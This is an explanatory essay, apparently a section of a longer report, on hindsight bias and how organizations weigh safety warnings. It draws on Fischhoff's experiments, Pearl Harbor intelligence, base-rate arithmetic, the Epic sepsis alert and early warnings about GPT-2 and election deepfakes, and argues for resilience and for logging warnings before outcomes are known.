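Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never had the chance to cause harm. After a disaster, people are much surer what somebody should have done. Defenders of the decision-makers think this confidence is largely an illusion. They argue that a large organization receives so many warnings that it has to ignore most of them, and that the one that came true stands out only in hindsight.

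### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

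Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkhas' chances at 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and all showed a rise, averaging 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than students told of a Gurkha victory did.

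People could not remove the effect by trying to ignore the outcome. In a second experiment, 80 students who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed the estimates of others who had not known it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Anyone who judges a manager after an accident has much the same task as this last group.

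FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's original tasks, with 890 participants, and two failures. But when Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004, they found a modest average effect, so the bias is probably real even if his tasks do not always produce it.

If hindsight bias doubles the odds people assign to a failure, it can change their verdict on whether ignoring a warning was reasonable. By the rough calculation for June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff should have halted the cyber tests if the risk of a serious incident was above 23 percent and halting had a large downside, or above 2 percent if the downside was small. Someone who now puts that risk at 30 percent might have put it at about 18 percent at the time. At 18 percent, continuing the tests was reasonable only if halting had a large downside.

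### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan could surprise the US fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941, when American intelligence was reading secret Japanese codes. She concluded that officials had plenty of true signals, such as decoded cables and reports of ship movements, but could not distinguish them from the noise, the conflicting or mistaken information that arrived at the same time. "There was as much noise as there were significant sounds," she wrote (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). Fischhoff, who writes in *Hindsight bias* that the book strongly influenced his experiments, quotes her remark that signals are "always crystal clear" after the event.

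If she is right, an accurate warning in the files proves little by itself. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox drawn from the work of Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence: accurate signals always precede a major intelligence failure, yet such failures are inevitable. The same may be true of any company so large that someone on its staff has warned of almost everything.

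*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) reconstructs what Navy analysts could have inferred when they stopped picking up radio traffic from Japan's aircraft carriers after November 26. Some intelligence reports read "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which could mean that the carriers were at home or that nobody knew where they were. In the reconstruction, an analyst who treated the silence as evidence would have grown steadily more worried about Hawaii. But on December 6, that analyst would still have put the chance of an attack there within a week at only 2.5 percent, and would have thought Manila Bay in the Philippines a much more likely target.

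### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's staff flag 200 risks in a year, and 2 of them are real. A review catches 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly passes 10 percent of the others as serious. On average it produces

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 198 = 1.8 + 19.8 = 21.6 alarms

Only 1.8 of these 21.6 alarms are real, so any one alarm has about an 8 percent chance of being right. The reviewers are good at their job, but most of their alarms are false because real risks are rare among the warnings they receive.

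Acting on an alarm pays only if it costs less than the probability that the alarm is right multiplied by the loss avoided. If each response costs $1 million, perhaps because it delays a product, whether to act depends on the size of the loss and on who bears it.

| Loss from a real risk | Share the company bears | Average saving to the company per alarm | Does a $1 million response pay for the company? |
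|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $0.83 million | No |
| $100 million | 100% | $8.3 million | Yes |
| $100 million | 10% | $0.83 million | No |

The manager in the first row is right to do nothing, since about 11 in 12 alarms will be false. When one is real, investigators will find a memo that predicted the loss and a manager who dismissed it. The manager in the third row has the same figures, but responding would save everyone combined $8.3 million on average.

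Pearl Harbor shows how far a large potential loss can lower the threshold for acting on a warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an alert in Hawaii would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as a successful attack. On that assumption, the best choice was to issue an alert on December 2, when the probability of an attack was still too small to show up on their graph. They chose this ratio because they found no record of how commanders had weighed the two harms. Sending the fleet to sea would have disrupted its training, and if an alert had done 5 percent as much harm as the attack, even the 2.5 percent risk on December 6 would not have justified one. People can defend any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, so the probability also needs supporting evidence.

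False alarms also wear people out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the medical records company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. When Andrew Wong and colleagues evaluated it at a Michigan hospital in 2021, about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a physician who ignored a typical alert would have been right about seven times in eight. But an alert may still be worth checking, because sepsis often kills and looking at a patient takes only a few minutes.

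A quick check is often the best response to a doubtful alarm. In the example of 200 risks, suppose a second, independent review is as accurate as the first and costs $50,000 per alarm. It would leave 1.62 real alarms and 1.98 false ones, so 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. An alarm confirmed by both reviews would justify a $1 million response even if the loss at stake were only $10 million. A manager may be sensible to refuse to stop a project on an 8 percent chance, but it is usually unreasonable to refuse a further check as well.

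### AI warnings that came too early

Some well-known warnings about AI were wrong or premature. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable text, and withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, since two graduate students had reproduced the full-size model in August for about $50,000 of computing.

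OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 but correctly predicted what people would try to do with later models. In May 2024, it announced that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. It said that using the models had not gained any of the campaigns a much larger audience.

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including material made with AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. But not many effective deepfakes followed. Meta said in December that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections, though Meta had reason to want a low figure,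 and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognize. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

By the US midterms two years later, AI had become a normal campaign tool. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave. Examples like these do not show whether AI ads changed any votes.

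Someone who dismissed the deepfake warnings in 2024 would have looked sensible for two years. A forecaster who warns too early, as Willison has about prompt injection, deserves less trust on timing but not necessarily on the danger. Precautions may also have prevented some of the harm, which makes these warnings as hard to judge as the year-2000 computer repairs. For example, less than three weeks after robocalls imitated Biden's voice, US regulators ruled that existing law restricted AI-generated voices in such calls.

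### Preparing without knowing which warning is right

If nobody can tell which warnings will come true, preparing for many kinds of harm may be better than acting on each alarm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organization based partly on this idea. They think the risks are real, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and want a broad set of defenses that includes alignment. They call resilience "the most neglected component today".

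Kapoor and Narayanan argue the point more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They write that restricting access to powerful AI depends on a single barrier, and that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones. Restrictions also burden companies and ordinary users for harm that criminals do. They recall that in the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials later relaxed the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

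Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine, once caused billions of dollars in damage. Engineers responded with safer browsers, automated testing, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, while computers stayed available to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar work done now to protect schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

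An organization can sometimes reasonably ignore individual warnings if it prepares to recover from accidents in general. Suppose two of 200 warnings are real, and each of those two risks would cost $10 million. Backups and a rehearsed recovery plan that halved the damage from any accident would save $10 million, and no one would have to work out which two warnings were real. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter drawing a similar lesson from Pearl Harbor: "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it".

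It is less clear whether resilience is still neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, although that figure also covered health research when the foundation first announced it in October 2025. But this money has only been promised, and in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned that US critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain the neglect by noting that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

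Resilience is a limited reason to ignore warnings, because some harms, such as Elaine Herzberg's death, can't be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but then someone else has to pay. A hospital, for example, may spend its own money protecting against a danger that a vendor could have reduced for less. They also concede that the internet's defenses developed only after a painful period in which 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

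### Warnings that were cheap to act on

Ignoring a warning because most warnings are false alarms is hardest to defend when the warning is specific and the precaution is easy. The FBI told cryptocurrency companies to run recruiters' coding tests in a virtual machine, which costs nothing. The UK AI Security Institute could have watched ten runs before starting the rest. Even an 8 percent chance that a warning is right justifies precautions like these when the possible loss is large.

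Repetition strengthens a warning if the sources are independent. In the example, an alarm is right 8 percent of the time, rising to 45 percent when a second, independent alarm flags the same risk. Engineer Leon Ray wrote two memos about the shuttle's O-rings, but both relied heavily on the same test, so the second added little. Uber had stronger grounds for concern because its phone checks, employees who objected to lone operators and Robbie Miller's email all pointed to the same weakness.

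Dated records also guard against one kind of hindsight bias. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then to recall their predictions up to six months later. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. People interviewed after an accident may therefore overstate how clearly they saw it coming. Miller's email avoids this problem because he sent it five days before the crash.

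But a dated record does not remove the bias entirely, because investigators still choose which records to read. As Fischhoff's students showed, knowing the outcome changes which facts seem relevant. To judge Uber's executives fairly, an investigator would read Miller's email alongside every other safety complaint they received that winter.

To defend a well-calculated gamble, an organization must also have counted everyone's losses. The externality model predicts that companies will leave out losses that fall on others, so a decision that is sound for the company can be bad for everyone else. Herzberg had no say in Uber's tests, and Hugging Face had none in OpenAI's. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would be too strict, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger without asking them. A fairer minimum is to count strangers' losses in full when deciding and to compensate them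 afterwards.

### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

Most research on ignored warnings starts with disasters and works backwards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and investigators find that managers had ignored a warning in nine of the ten. How damning that is depends on how often managers also ignored warnings in the other 990 projects.

| Successful projects in which managers also ignored a warning | Disaster rate after an ignored warning | Disaster rate otherwise |
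|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% (9 in 900) | 1% (1 in 100) |
| 30% | 2.9% (9 in 306) | 0.14% (1 in 694) |

In the first row, ignoring warnings made no difference to how often disasters happened. In the second, disasters were about 20 times as common after an ignored warning. Researchers who study only the ten disasters would see the same nine memos in both cases, and more case studies of the same kind would not help them tell the two apart. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* cites a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, but finding drift in many industries does not show how often it leads to an accident.

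Researchers in software security have studied how often published warnings are followed by attacks. In *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2020) examined about 76,000 published software flaws and found evidence that attackers had used only about 5 percent of them. Companies cannot repair every flaw at once, so leaving some alone is reasonable, and the data help them choose which to fix first. The share of flaws that attackers use could rise as AI makes attacks easier to write.

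A similar study of AI warnings would have to begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Several companies could log every safety warning on the day it arrived, with the harm it predicted, the cheapest remedy and the company's response. Outside researchers would rate how specific each warning in a random sample was, then count harms and near misses over the next two years. If a company acted on a warning and no harm followed, researchers would struggle to tell whether the precaution had worked or the warning had been a false alarm. To get around this, companies that lack the staff to fully review every minor warning could choose at random which ones to review.

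If 2 percent of specific warnings and 0.5 percent of vague ones came true, researchers would need about 860 warnings of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A single company might take years to collect that many, so several would have to pool their records, including records of warnings they chose to ignore.
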